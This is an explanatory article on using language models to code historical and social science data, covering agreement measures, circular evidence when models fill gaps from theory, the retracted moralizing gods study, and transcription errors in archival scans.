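# Language models as coders of historical and social science data, and the risk of circular evidence

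## What coding is and how language models do it

In history and the social sciences, coding means turning a source or a body of knowledge into values of defined variables. For example, one coder might read a news report of a clash and record the date, the place, the two sides and the number of dead. Another might rate how a country's newspapers treated the opposition last year on a scale from 0 to 4. Researchers often call this annotation when the material is a given text. The values fill tables with thousands of rows, and scholars run comparisons and regressions on them to find out, for example, whether democracy is in retreat.

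Since about 2023, researchers have been using large language models for this work. These are the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next in a passage. They are quick and cheap, but their training text includes much of the scholarship that the coded data are meant to test, along with accounts of how events turned out. A theory can therefore influence the coding, and the resulting data can then appear to support that theory. The size of this risk depends a good deal on the kind of coding.

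### One row of a coded dataset

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) publishes a table of deadly organised violence since 1989, with 417,968 events in its 2026 version. The row with identifier 4 has 49 fields. It records a clash between the government of Yemen and al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula on 25 September 2010, on a road near Al-Eman University in the capital, Sana'a. It also records two deaths on the government's side, and lists the Interior Ministry as the original source of the information, along with two press reports.

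According to the headline of one of those reports, al-Qaeda said it killed 14 people in a bus ambush. The row gives 2 deaths as the low, best and high estimates. The reason is probably a rule in the codebook, the document that defines each variable and settles hard cases. Coders enter the highest *reliable* figure as the high estimate and leave out unreasonable claims. Högbladh (2026), in *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook*, describes the program as highly conservative about deaths. Someone had to judge the group's claim, but the finished table shows only the resulting figure.

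Codebooks also define what counts as a case. UCDP includes an event only if at least one person died. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) sets no such minimum for battles, so it can include an exchange of fire that UCDP leaves out because no one died. ACLED also requires at least three people for a protest, and if a group abducts a civilian and then kills him, the coder records only the attack.

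People have traditionally done this work by hand. ACLED relies on trained researchers who read sources in more than 75 languages, and it publishes weekly after several stages of internal review. When documents can't settle a question, projects ask specialists. The Varieties of Democracy project, V-Dem, typically collects ratings from five experts for each country and year, out of a pool of more than 4,000, because many features of democracy are not directly observable. For example, anyone can look up whether a legislature has the right to investigate the executive, but judging how far it does so in practice requires someone who knows the country. Experts differ in severity and in how they read the scale, so V-Dem has them rate some of the same countries and some invented ones. A statistical model uses the overlap to estimate each expert's reliability and adjust for differences in how they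 score. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) lists 531 indicators.

### When the model is the coder

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) works through a small example from education research. University students talk with a simple chatbot about a study goal for the coming week, and the researchers want to score how specific each goal is as 0, 1 or 2. They write the codebook's definition of each score into a prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, perhaps with a few scored examples. A short program then adds one conversation to the prompt, sends it to the model, stores the reply and repeats this for each conversation.

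Without a set format, a model may reply "two" for one conversation and "this conversation scores a 2" for another. To get a number for the table, some researchers write a rule that searches the reply for a valid label. Others use a setting that forces the reply into a fixed form, here a whole number from 0 to 2 and a line of reasoning. The program copies the number into the table beside the conversation's identifier, and the researcher compares some of the model's scores with scores from people.

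A language model labels a text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the text so far. The label is the most probable continuation, which Fang and colleagues warn may not be the correct one. These probabilities depend on both the text in the prompt and what the model learned in training.

Any weakness in the codebook carries over into the prompt. Ferrara (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI*, written for economic historians, advises giving the model an "uncertain" category, since a forced choice produces confident-looking labels for cases that a person should review. Changes in vocabulary can also cause errors. Before the 1880s, American newspapers rarely used "lynching" for mob killings, so a prompt that relies on that word will miss some of them.

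Language models are attractive as coders partly because they are cheap. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) put 53 V-Dem questions about each of 171 countries to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, using the codebook's wording. One question concerns media bias against the opposition, with answers from 0 (the media cover only the official party) to 4 (they cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially). The coding cost less than €150, whereas human coders would probably have cost several tens of thousands of euros. A model can also rate every country on the list, while a human expert knows only a few.

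Coding very large collections is still expensive. Ferrara estimates that sending 20 million historical newspaper pages to a frontier model would cost about $600,000. For a study of how American newspapers wrote about Chinese immigrants around the time of the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, he first narrowed 524,458 pages to the 11,011 that mentioned Chinese people, and paid to process only those.

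### Measuring agreement

Projects that use human coders often have two people code the same cases separately, then report how well the two agree. Researchers judge models the same way, by how well they agree with a hand-coded sample. Fang and colleagues print the first ten pairs of scores from their case, produced before they improved the prompt. The counts are below.

| Expert's score | Model gave 0 | Model gave 1 | Model gave 2 | Total |
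|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of cases on which the two agree, the diagonal of the table: 3 out of 10, or 0.30.

Cohen's kappa adjusts the observed agreement between two coders for the agreement expected by chance. The expert gave a 1 in 60% of cases and the model in 30%, so two coders scoring at random at those rates would both give a 1 in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of cases. For a score of 2 the product is 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, and for 0 it is zero, since the model never gave a 0. Expected agreement is therefore 0.32. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the expected, divided by one minus the expected, which here is (0.30 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about −0.03. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so the model agreed with the expert no more often than random scoring would.

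Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 values for each category. A category's F1 is twice the number of cases in which both the model and the expert chose it, divided by the number of times the model chose it plus the number of times the expert did. Here, F1 is 0 for a score of 0, 2/9 = 0.22 for a score of 1 and 4/9 = 0.44 for a score of 2, so macro-F1 is 0.22. Every category counts equally in the average, however rare it is.

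Macro-F1 weights all classes equally, which matters when the cases of interest are rare. Ferrara's example is a newspaper archive in which one page in a thousand reports a lynching. A classifier that marks every page as irrelevant is 99.9% accurate but finds none of the reports. Its kappa is 0 and its macro-F1 is about 0.50, so both measures make the failure visible.

In all seven disagreements, the model scored exactly one point above the expert. This is the most useful fact in the table, and none of the three numbers shows it. Fang and colleagues read the model's stated reasons and found that it gave goals higher scores for being measurable and actionable as well as specific, because the prompt had defined specificity too loosely. After several revisions to the prompt, agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles more than two coders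 and can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

Human coders are not a fixed standard either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one concept from each of 14 published political science studies, drew 100 texts for each, and coded them independently. Their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. For one of the tasks with low agreement, a clearer codebook raised alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64. The three had no training or practice rounds for these tasks, so a trained coding team would presumably agree more often. Still, a model cannot be expected to match human coding when the human coders disagree with each other.

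### Two questions that sort coding tasks

Weidmann and colleagues sort coding tasks by whether the researcher supplies the material and how much the coder must interpret. Taking the time and place of a protest from a news report is easy on both counts, because the researcher supplies the report and the answer is in it. Deciding whether a social media post frames an issue in a particular way also starts from a supplied text, but takes judgement. Checking a factual claim takes little interpretation, but the coder must know or find the facts. Rating whether opposition parties are independent of the regime is hard on both counts, because nobody can list in advance what a coder should read, and the coder must also interpret the answer categories.

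Most of what follows depends on what material the coder is given. In source-based coding, the coder gets a document and must code what is in it. In recall-based coding, the coder gets only a question about a case ("Niger, 2023, media bias?") and answers from what it already knows.

When a model codes from a document, a second reader can check the text and settle at least some disputes, but when it codes from recall there is only another opinion to compare. Weidmann and colleagues therefore call a disagreement between model and experts a "difference" where others would say "error", because nobody knows the true value. One of their models rated nearly every country as more democratic than the experts did. Recall also provides nothing to correct the model's prior, meaning what it expects about a case from its training. The prior can still affect how a model reads a document, but the text may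 contradict it.

Coding from recall is older than language models, and V-Dem's experts do it every year. But V-Dem can compare the coding habits of five experts with different careers, while five answers from one model all draw on the same training.

Models that can search the web fall between source-based coding and recall. Ferrara warns against asking a model for historical statistics from memory, because it will give a wrong figure as confidently as a right one. He thinks search helps, although a model can't reliably tell whether the page it found is authoritative. If the model saves the pages it used, a reader can check the label much as in source-based coding, but otherwise the reader is no better off than with recall.

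### How far the practice has spread

Long before 2023, researchers automated coding by counting words from dictionaries or training classifiers on hand-labelled examples. For cheap human labels, they hired crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a fee. Then, in 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli published *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*. According to Nakamura and colleagues' summary, the early models agreed with reference labels from human annotators more often than crowd workers did.

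Their replication brings the comparison up to 2026, with 13 models and 165 crowd workers all using the same codebooks. On the seven tasks where the three authors agreed most with each other (average alpha 0.61), every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the seven harder tasks, the authors' alpha with each other was only 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. Crowd workers agreed with the authors less than these models did on both sets. This is good evidence that current models read a supplied text about as consistently as careful graduate students do. All 14 tasks were source-based, so the replication provides no evidence about recall.

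The methods literature mostly favors annotation by language models, at least under some conditions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) screened 1,592 papers and kept 93 that test models as annotators or give guidance on using them. Of these, 85 recommend model annotation under at least some conditions and 8 advise against it. Among the 85, 48 disregard validation. Only four of the 93 mention that faulty labels can lead to false conclusions in later statistical analysis, a risk that Baumann and colleagues demonstrated by replication. Because the 93 are papers about the method, these counts measure what methodologists recommend and only indirectly what researchers do. As a rough indication of use, the search for *Depth and Autonomy* (2025) found 955 social science articles from 2023 to August 2025 that mention language models, including some that only study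 the models.

By 2026, coding with language models had spread well into history. Ferrara's review covers patent records, the rules of colonial guilds, censorship in early modern England and legislators' speeches. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) argues that the newest models can solve open historical problems, which he says they could not do even a year earlier. GPT-6 Astra deciphered a German army message of 1941 that had resisted decryption, and it identified the French alchemical text behind a passage that Isaac Newton had translated into Latin.

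Breen adds that the models do best where someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer. That is possible for a decipherment but not for a score for media bias in Niger. Frode Weierud, who researches historical codes, confirmed that the archive references Astra cited for the decipherment were correct, but could not establish whether it had got into the German federal archive's digitised collections or found the files somewhere else.

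## When evidence becomes circular

When no document settles a case, a coder still has to enter a value and may choose the one a theory predicts. If researchers then use the data to test that theory, part of the agreement they find came from the coder. Evidence for a claim is circular when whoever produced the data partly assumed the claim or something that implies it.

### Why circular data carry less weight

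Data support a theory only to the extent that they would have come out differently if the theory were false. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data if the theory is true divided by their probability if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the data are not evidence for or against the theory.

Suppose a textbook theory holds that large polities tend to have some trait, such as a standing army. (A polity is any politically organised society, from a chiefdom to an empire.) Suppose also that 90% of large polities have the trait if the theory is true, and 50% if it is false. If a coder always reports the truth, each report that a large polity has the trait has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 in favour of the theory. Ten such reports from unrelated polities have a combined ratio of 1.8 to the tenth power, or about 357, which is strong support.

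Now suppose the coder writes "present" for a share w of the large polities only because the theory predicts it, and reports the truth for the rest. The probability of a "present" is then w + 0.9(1 − w) if the theory is true and w + 0.5(1 − w) if it is false. As w grows, the ratio of the first probability to the second falls towards 1.

| Share filled in from the theory (w) | Ratio for one "present" | Ratio for ten |
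|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 357 |
| 40% | 1.34 | 19 |
| 80% | 1.09 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A reader who assumes that every code comes from the sources will assign the ten codes a likelihood ratio of 357, but the correct ratio is only 19 if the coder draws 40% of all codes from the theory. Codes that contradict the theory keep their full weight as evidence, because the theory never prompts a coder to write "absent" for a large polity. The ratio for an "absent" code is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 whatever share of codes comes from the theory, short of 100%.

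Circularity is a separate problem from error. If the theory happens to be true of every polity, a coder who follows it makes no mistakes, and checking the codes against a perfect record would reveal no errors. But the codes still don't support the theory, because the coder would have assigned the same ones if it were false.

*False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) describes a related problem in machine learning, using sepsis as an example. Doctors define sepsis partly by a rise of at least two points in an organ-failure score, which they calculate from measurements such as bilirubin and creatinine. Programs that predict sepsis often get those same measurements as input, so they can score almost perfectly by reconstructing the definition. A social scientist could make the same mistake by counting army size towards a rating of "state capacity" and then finding that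 capacity predicts army size. In both cases, readers can find the overlap in the written definitions, whereas no codebook lists the assumptions a language model picks up in training.

### An example with 200 polities

In a hypothetical sample of 100 large and 100 small polities, exactly half of each group has the trait, so the trait is unrelated to size. Sources settle 60 cases in each group, split evenly between present and absent, and the model codes all of these correctly. For the other 40 in each group, the sources give no evidence and the model follows the textbook theory, coding the trait as present in large polities and absent in small ones.

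| | Large polities | Small polities |
|---|---|---|
| Truly have the trait | 50 | 50 |
| Coded present, from sources | 30 | 30 |
| Coded present, from the theory | 40 | 0 |
| All coded present | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong codes | 20 | 20 |

The coded rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points, although the true gap is zero. A chi-square test compares these counts with the 50 per cell expected if size made no difference. Each of the four cells (present and absent, large and small) is off by 20, so the statistic is 4 × 20² / 50 = 32. Chance would produce a value at least that high fewer than twice in a hundred million tables.

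The usual quality measures do little to reveal the problem. The model is right in 160 of 200 cases, an accuracy of 80%. The trait is present in 100 polities, and the model also codes it as present in 100, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Nakamura and colleagues' human coders agreed about as well on their easier tasks.

Random errors at the same accuracy do much less harm. If the model gets each case wrong with probability 0.2, whatever the polity's size, it codes on average 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of each group as present. The expected gap is zero, though in any one dataset the gap would typically be about 6 points in either direction. Random error weakens a real relationship, so that true rates of 70% and 30% would come out as 62% and 38%, but it doesn't tend to create one. Accuracy and kappa are about the same as before, so neither measure shows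 whether a coder's errors are likely to create a false relationship.

Coding the 40 silent cases in each group as unknown also removes the gap, because 30 of the remaining 60 cases (50%) are coded as present in both groups. However, this drops 80 cases from the comparison.

The theory-following coder can even hide evidence against the theory. In general, the coded gap is 60% of the true gap plus 40 points. If 30% of large polities and 70% of small ones actually had the trait, the table would show 58% for large polities and 42% for small ones, a 16-point gap in the direction the theory predicts.

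### The general condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give the general rule for regressions on a model's labels. They define the error in a label as the difference between what the model wrote and what the researcher or an expert would have written after careful reading. When the coded variable is the outcome that a regression explains, they show that

estimated coefficient = true coefficient + coefficient from regressing the errors on the explanatory variables.

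In the example, a false "present" is an error of +1 and a false "absent" an error of −1. The errors average +0.2 among large polities and −0.2 among small ones, so regressing them on size gives 0.4. The true coefficient is zero, so these errors produce the whole estimated gap of 40 points. Differential error, meaning error that varies with another variable in the analysis, biases the estimate even when the errors average zero, as they do over these 200 cases.

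High accuracy limits bias but does not rule it out. Ludwig and colleagues prove that if every label lies within some margin of the right one, the distortion stays within a fixed multiple of that margin, but some patterns of error within the margin still bias the result. Only labels that always match the careful reading are safe for every question. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) write that a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias", but that is too strong for a difference in rates. With two equal groups, 5% of labels wrong can create a gap of at most 10 points. In 200 cases, the chi-square for such a gap is only 2, too small to report as a finding. In 10,000 cases it is 100, and cheap coding makes tables of that size easy to produce.

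Groups of unequal size allow much larger gaps. Suppose only one polity in ten is large, and all the errors are large polities wrongly coded as having the trait. At 95% accuracy, half of the large polities can be miscoded this way, so the coded rates become 100% for large polities and 50% for the rest.

The coded variable can also be on the explaining side. A model might rate a country's political instability in a given year, for example, and the researcher might use the ratings to explain civil war. Random errors then usually shrink the estimated effect. But if the model remembers that a war broke out the next year and rates the country as less stable for that reason, the errors line up with the outcome and can inflate the effect. (Ludwig and colleagues treat a model's exposure to outcomes it is meant to predict as a problem of its own.)

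Differential error is the broader idea, because it need not involve the theory at all. A model that reads English newspapers more accurately than Arabic ones will make errors that correlate with region, and through region with many other things, even if the hypothesis has no influence on its coding. But Ludwig and colleagues' definition can miss circularity, because it measures error against careful human reading. Where the sources don't contain the answer, the human reader may fill in the same textbook answer as the model, so the measured error is zero even though the evidence is still circular. A hand-coded sample can repair the 200-polity table only if its coders leave such cases open or find better sources for them.

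### How much theory a coder may use

Philosophers of science call observation theory-laden when what observers report depends on theories they already hold. In N. R. Hanson's example, Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watch the same dawn. Tycho, who thinks the Sun circles the Earth, sees the Sun climb, while Kepler sees the horizon drop away from a stationary Sun. Theory-ladenness threatens the ideal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, that particular perspectives and community bias do not influence results. Coding can't fully meet that ideal, because a codebook is itself a piece of theory. To code "moralizing gods", for example, someone must first decide what counts as a god and what counts as moral.

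So some use of theory must be legitimate, and the philosopher John Worrall offers a way to tell which. He wrote about the reverse case, in which scientists use data to build a theory. Worrall asks whether they used the data to construct the theory, and he sees no reason why the order in time should matter. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it, and Worrall still counts the explanation as strong support for Einstein's theory. He gives the creationist account of the fossil record no such credit, because its defenders used the fossils to construct it. In a passage quoted in Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Worrall adds that people can work any core idea into a system with the right consequences, so a good fit alone gives no reason to prefer that idea. Circular coding produces the same kind of fit by adjusting the data.

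A strict ban on using theory would go too far, though. Mayo (2014) argues that using the same data twice matters only if it changes how strongly the fit between data and hypothesis counts as evidence. A historian might search temple archives for oaths because a theory predicts oaths there. Her search still tests the theory as long as she writes "absent" when the archives hold none. But if she relies on the theory to write "present" for a polity with no archive, that entry doesn't test it.

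Checking whether a coding technique works can also become circular. The sociologist Harry Collins claimed that experimenters can judge whether a technique is working only by whether it gives the results they expect. Culp replies in *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry* that they can break this circle when techniques that rest on different theoretical assumptions give the same result. A researcher who trusts a model because its ratings look right for the countries she knows is in the position Collins described. By Culp's reasoning, a second model helps her little if it learned from the same books, while a tax register or an excavation could help a great deal.

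### The dispute over moralizing gods

Researchers ran into this problem with human coders well before they used language models. The Big Gods hypothesis holds that belief in gods who punish immoral behaviour helped strangers cooperate, and so helped large societies form. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François et al., *Nature*, 2019) tested this hypothesis with Seshat, a databank of past societies that research assistants and academic specialists fill in together. The researchers coded 414 polities in 30 regions over 10,000 years. For each polity, they combined 51 measures, such as population and levels of government, into a single score for social complexity, and used four more variables to record belief in moral punishment by gods or by forces such as karma.

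In the 12 regions with data from before and after moralizing gods appeared, Whitehouse and colleagues found that social complexity had risen more than five times as fast beforehand. If such gods helped societies grow, complexity should have risen faster after they appeared. In 10 of the 12 regions, the gods appeared within a century of the complexity score passing 0.6, which corresponds to roughly a million people. The team concluded that moralizing gods usually follow the growth of large societies.

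In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) examined the public data and analysis scripts. Of the 801 observations in the statistical tests, 490 (61%) were coded "unknown" or "suspected unknown" for moralizing gods. The scripts converted all of these to "absent", which the original paper did not mention. The correlation between a missing value and an absence was 0.97, which implies that only about a dozen of the other 311 observations were recorded absences. In the 12 regions of the main test, coders had recorded only one known absence before moralizing gods first appeared, and it was in China's middle Yellow River valley.

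The unknowns were mostly small and early societies, because evidence about belief tends to start with writing. Whitehouse and colleagues had considered this objection and noted that writing came before moralizing gods in 9 of the 12 regions, by 400 years on average. They took this as a sign that the beliefs had not been widespread earlier, though they could not rule out that they had been. Beheim and colleagues pointed to Hawai'i, where moralizing gods first appear in the dataset with the arrival of the Europeans who wrote the beliefs down. Reconstructions from Polynesian ethnography suggest that Hawaiians believed in such gods well before that.

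The replacement rule implied that gods appear when writing does. Writing tends to come with complexity, so the rule indirectly implied that gods follow complexity. A coder who marks cases with no evidence as "absent" because the polities are small would produce much the same table.

Beheim and colleagues then moved the gods' first appearance in each region back by 100 years, the smallest step the data allow, and again compared growth in the seven centuries before and after. The original test had shown faster growth before the gods appeared (t = −4.87), but the repeat showed faster growth afterwards (t = 3.44). Much of this change comes from six regions where the gods arrived with conquerors or missionaries, because the dataset gave conquered regions the conqueror's population. The recorded populations of the Deccan, Sogdiana and the Kachi Plain each jump from a few thousand people to 18–22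 million within a century, just before their gods appear. Moving the date back 100 years puts the jump after the gods' appearance. Without the six regions, the test showed no clear difference in growth (P = 0.188), and the dates had to move back 300 years before it showed faster growth after the gods appeared.

Patrick Savage, who shared first authorship of the original paper, objected to the shift in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*. He argued that when a god is known to have spread from an already complex society, moving its arrival back contradicts the history. His objection is fair, but the data still lack information about what people in those regions believed before the newcomers came. The critics' other reanalysis also has a weakness. It kept only the known values, and nearly all of them are "present", so any model fitted to them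 will find moralizing gods likely even in very small societies. The critique establishes that the data could not show whether complex societies or moralizing gods came first, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking that the gods did.

Retraction Watch (2021) reports that Beheim's group posted its objections in May 2019 and that *Nature* accepted them in February 2021. Whitehouse's team retracted the paper that July. The team accepted that it should have labelled the relevant cases "absent" or "inferred absent" in the data instead of converting unknowns during the analysis, but maintained that its conclusions still had strong support. Beheim told the site that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the team's failure to say how much data was missing. Keio University's press release, *Big data reveals coevolution of religion and society over 10,000 years* (2019), now carries a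 retraction notice, but its subtitle still calls religious beliefs a consequence of large-scale societies.

Whitehouse, François and colleagues published a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, in June 2022. It reports that the largest increases in complexity do precede Big Gods. A companion analysis found that warfare and agriculture drove both complexity and moralizing religion. Lightner, Bendixen and Purzycki (2022) replied in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft* that problems at every step, from the coding onwards, made it impossible to test the hypothesis, and they called the question unresolved.

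By then the argument had moved to the "inferred absent" codes. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Big Gods and big science*, defend them with 210 pages of narrative and 219 pages of tables that give a reason for each. For the Paris Basin between 3200 and 27 BCE, they infer that interpersonal morality was not the main concern of religion. They reason that no known pre-Christian polytheism in Europe had that concern, and they extend the pattern back to periods without texts. They also write that the religions of early and small-scale societies are less likely to be highly moralizing. That may well be right, but using it to code a case that lacks direct evidence would assume part of what the data are meant to test.

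The revised codes sometimes go against that expectation, which is a good sign. Turchin and colleagues now record or infer some moral punishment in eight places where societies were small and had little or no writing. These include Hawai'i from 1000 CE, Latium from 3600 BCE, the Paris Basin from 3200 BCE and Sogdiana from 2000 BCE. The last three were among the 12 regions in the original test. The new measure is broader than the old one, so this doesn't prove each old zero wrong, but the project's own specialists no longer treat moral punishment as simply absent in those centuries. For the Mande people of the inland Niger Delta, the team left the code as "unknown".

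Beheim and colleagues could count 490 unknown values because the Seshat coders had marked them "unknown". If a language model had filled the same cells with "absent", the table would have had no missing values to count.

### Human coders know the theories too

Seshat's specialists had read a lot about religion and empire before they coded anything, and the Paris Basin code is the kind of inference a model might make. Political scientists also argue over whether V-Dem's experts share a bias. Theory therefore influences hand coding too, and it is more useful to compare how the expectations of many people, or of one model, accumulate across a table of codes.

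Suppose many people code the 200 polities and disagree about the theory. Some fill the silent cases with the textbook answer, and the rest, who hold a rival theory, fill them with the opposite. If three quarters follow the textbook, the spurious gap falls from 40 points to 20, and if half do, it disappears. Every coder is biased, but their disagreement makes the biases partly or fully cancel. If the whole profession believes the textbook, the gap is 40 points again, and hiring more coders will not reduce it.

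When a researcher averages the scores of k coders whose errors are equally variable and have a correlation of r with each other, the average keeps a share r + (1 − r)/k of a single coder's error variance. With five coders, that share is 36% if the correlation is 0.2 and 92% if it is 0.9, so in the second case the other four coders add almost nothing. Five runs of one model are likely to be near 92% wherever the error comes from training.

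In human coding projects, each person's habits also tend to affect only part of the data. Seshat paired research assistants with specialists in particular polities, had a second team check the entries, and recorded disagreements so that analysts could run their tests under each reading. A specialist with a strong view about Egypt could distort the Egyptian entries, but a single model applies the same biases to Egypt, Hawai'i and the Paris Basin, so its errors are much more likely to correlate with variables such as size or date.

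Rival researchers provided another safeguard in the moralizing gods case. The 15 critics included Ara Norenzayan, whose 2013 book set out the Big Gods hypothesis, and six people who worked on a competing database of religious history, so they had good reason to check the scripts. If ten teams now test a theory on ten new datasets, all coded by one popular model, a reader will probably count ten separate confirmations. But if the model uses the textbook account to fill in cases where the sources are silent, all ten datasets will contain the same mistake, and a rival team that recodes the data with the same model will reproduce it. Switching to another company's model gives some independence, but only to the extent that the two models learned different things, and developers train their models on much of the same public text.

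Models do have one advantage over experts. A researcher can give a model the same passage again with the polity's name and size removed, and see whether the code changes. A specialist on Rome who has coded a passage about Rome can't reread it without knowing which polity it describes.

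## Turning archives into data

Before anyone can run a regression on an archive, software reads the page images, writes out the text, picks out the fields the researcher wants and sorts some of them into standard categories. For example, entry 19488 in the German patent register for 1882 is for W. Lorenz of Vienna. It gives the name of his agent in Berlin, a title (an oven that runs continuously) and the date 26 January 1882. In a finished dataset, this becomes a row with a number, a holder, a place, a title, a date and a technical class. The class comes from a heading further up in the register.

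All of this is source-based coding, but at every step a language model can fill in a plausible value instead of reading it from the source, and the table doesn't show which values were guessed.

### Reading the image

Older optical character recognition (OCR) programs work mainly from the shapes of letters, so a poor scan tends to produce garbled words that a reader will notice. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, also use context to guess damaged words. According to Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026), these models improved rapidly because AI developers had used up the text on the web and wanted to extract more training material from scanned documents, a goal that had little to do with archives. A silently corrected misspelling does no harm in training data.

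Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested both kinds of program on 175 pages from a microfilm archive of the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973–1985, a source for human rights investigations. They measured the character error rate (CER), which is the number of characters that must be changed, deleted or inserted to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. On the median page, the best model, Qwen 3.6, had a CER of 1.72%, against 5.74% for the best of the older programs, DocTR. But Qwen's average was slightly higher, at 11.17% against DocTR's 10.23%, because models occasionally fail badly, for instance by skipping a large part of a page.

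Other errors hardly affect the error rate. The prompt included instructions to preserve the original spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text as illegible. Most models still wrote plausible words for a patch of film with no readable text. Different models wrote different words for the same patch, which suggests that the words came from what each model had learned about language. Some models added names to lists that were perfectly clear. Elsewhere, models replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, mostly where the page was legible.

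An extra name adds perhaps 15 characters to a page of several thousand, but in an archive of this kind it could connect a real person to an event they had no part in. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but do not report how often they occur. They also tested only models they could run on their own computers, which excludes the strongest commercial ones.

### Spelling and names

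A transcriber can copy a page exactly or modernise it, and either is legitimate if a written rule specifies which. For example, volunteers who transcribed the Copenhagen burial register for 1861–1911 had instructions to copy each cause of death faithfully, except for abbreviations, spelling variants and obvious slips. *Automated Coding of Historical Danish Cause of Death Data Using String Similarity* (Ludvigsen, Perner and colleagues, 2023) quotes the rule, so users of the data know what the volunteers changed.

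Models follow such rules less reliably. On the Uruguayan pages, Qwen corrected the misspelling *avejas* but left *permamentes* unchanged, although the prompt prohibited both kinds of correction. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) tested models on modernising the spelling of Early Modern English texts while leaving proper names alone. Most models were more than 97% accurate, but the errors included a proper name changed to its modern spelling.

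Models can also make a text look older than it is. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested them on eighteenth-century Russian printing and found that GPT-4o inserted archaic characters in 59% of files. Models mixed the conventions of that period with earlier Church Slavonic and modern Russian ones. A linguist who used these transcripts to date a change in spelling would partly be measuring spellings that the model introduced.

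When a model transcribes a name, the more likely reading may be someone else's name. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) cites work by Bottaioli and colleagues on birth certificates, in which models trained to transcribe and standardise middle names in one step sometimes invented a middle name for a person who had none.

Standardising names is much older than language models. *Large Scale Genealogical Information Extraction From Handwritten Quebec Parish Records* (2023) used handwriting software that copied each word literally, then a separate program that chose the best match from a list of more than 1.8 million names. Matching can also turn a rare name into a common one, but the literal reading exists beside the standard name, so anyone can compare them. When a model reads and standardises in one step, it may leave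 no literal reading to compare.

### The German patent register

Griesshaber and Streb (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans*, turned 9,562 scanned pages of the German patent register into a dataset of 306,070 patents granted between 1877 and 1918. Gemini 2.5 Pro copied the entries from each page. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, flagged entries that continued into the next column or page so that a program could rejoin them. The same model then split each entry into five fields. The models cost about $1,200, whereas student assistants would have cost at least €245,000.

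To check quality, Griesshaber and Streb drew one page at random from each of the 41 volumes and had two student research assistants enter the same data by hand. At first they thought the model had invented the entries that differed between the two datasets, but many were entries the assistants had skipped. The assistants then corrected their work until nobody could find any more errors, and the corrected version, with 1,385 entries, became the reference.

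| | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Entries produced | 1,373 | 1,385 |
| Reference entries matched | 1,358 (98.05%) | 1,378 (99.49%) |
| Patent number correct | 97.86% | 99.49% |
| Date correct | 98.53% | 98.91% |
| Location correct | 90.65% | 91.36% |
| Patent holder correct | 94.92% | 92.16% |
| Title correct | 96.91% | 93.40% |

An entry counts as matched if at least 90% of its characters agree with the reference, and the percentages for the five fields cover matched entries only. The students missed 27 entries and the models 7. Students also swapped digits, writing 299187 for 299178, and repeated titles from the entry above. Much of the models' lower score on titles comes from an error few historians would mind: Gemini usually failed to reproduce the long s (ſ), an old letterform that the students were told to copy. Gemini had a lower character error rate than the students on 27 of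 the 41 pages and a higher one on 13, with one tie. Both made more errors from 1894, when the register changed from Roman to Gothic type.

Griesshaber and Streb list five serious errors by the model on the 41 pages. It invented part of one title, ended another entry with four words that were not on the page, lost the beginning of an entry, and dropped a priority claim (a note that the patent relied on an earlier application). It also misread *Versteinung* (turning to stone) as *Verkoksung* (turning coal into coke), which was probably a more common subject for patents. Correcting that word takes five keystrokes. On a page of about 34 entries with some 150 characters each, the misreading adds only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, but it moves the patent to a different industry.

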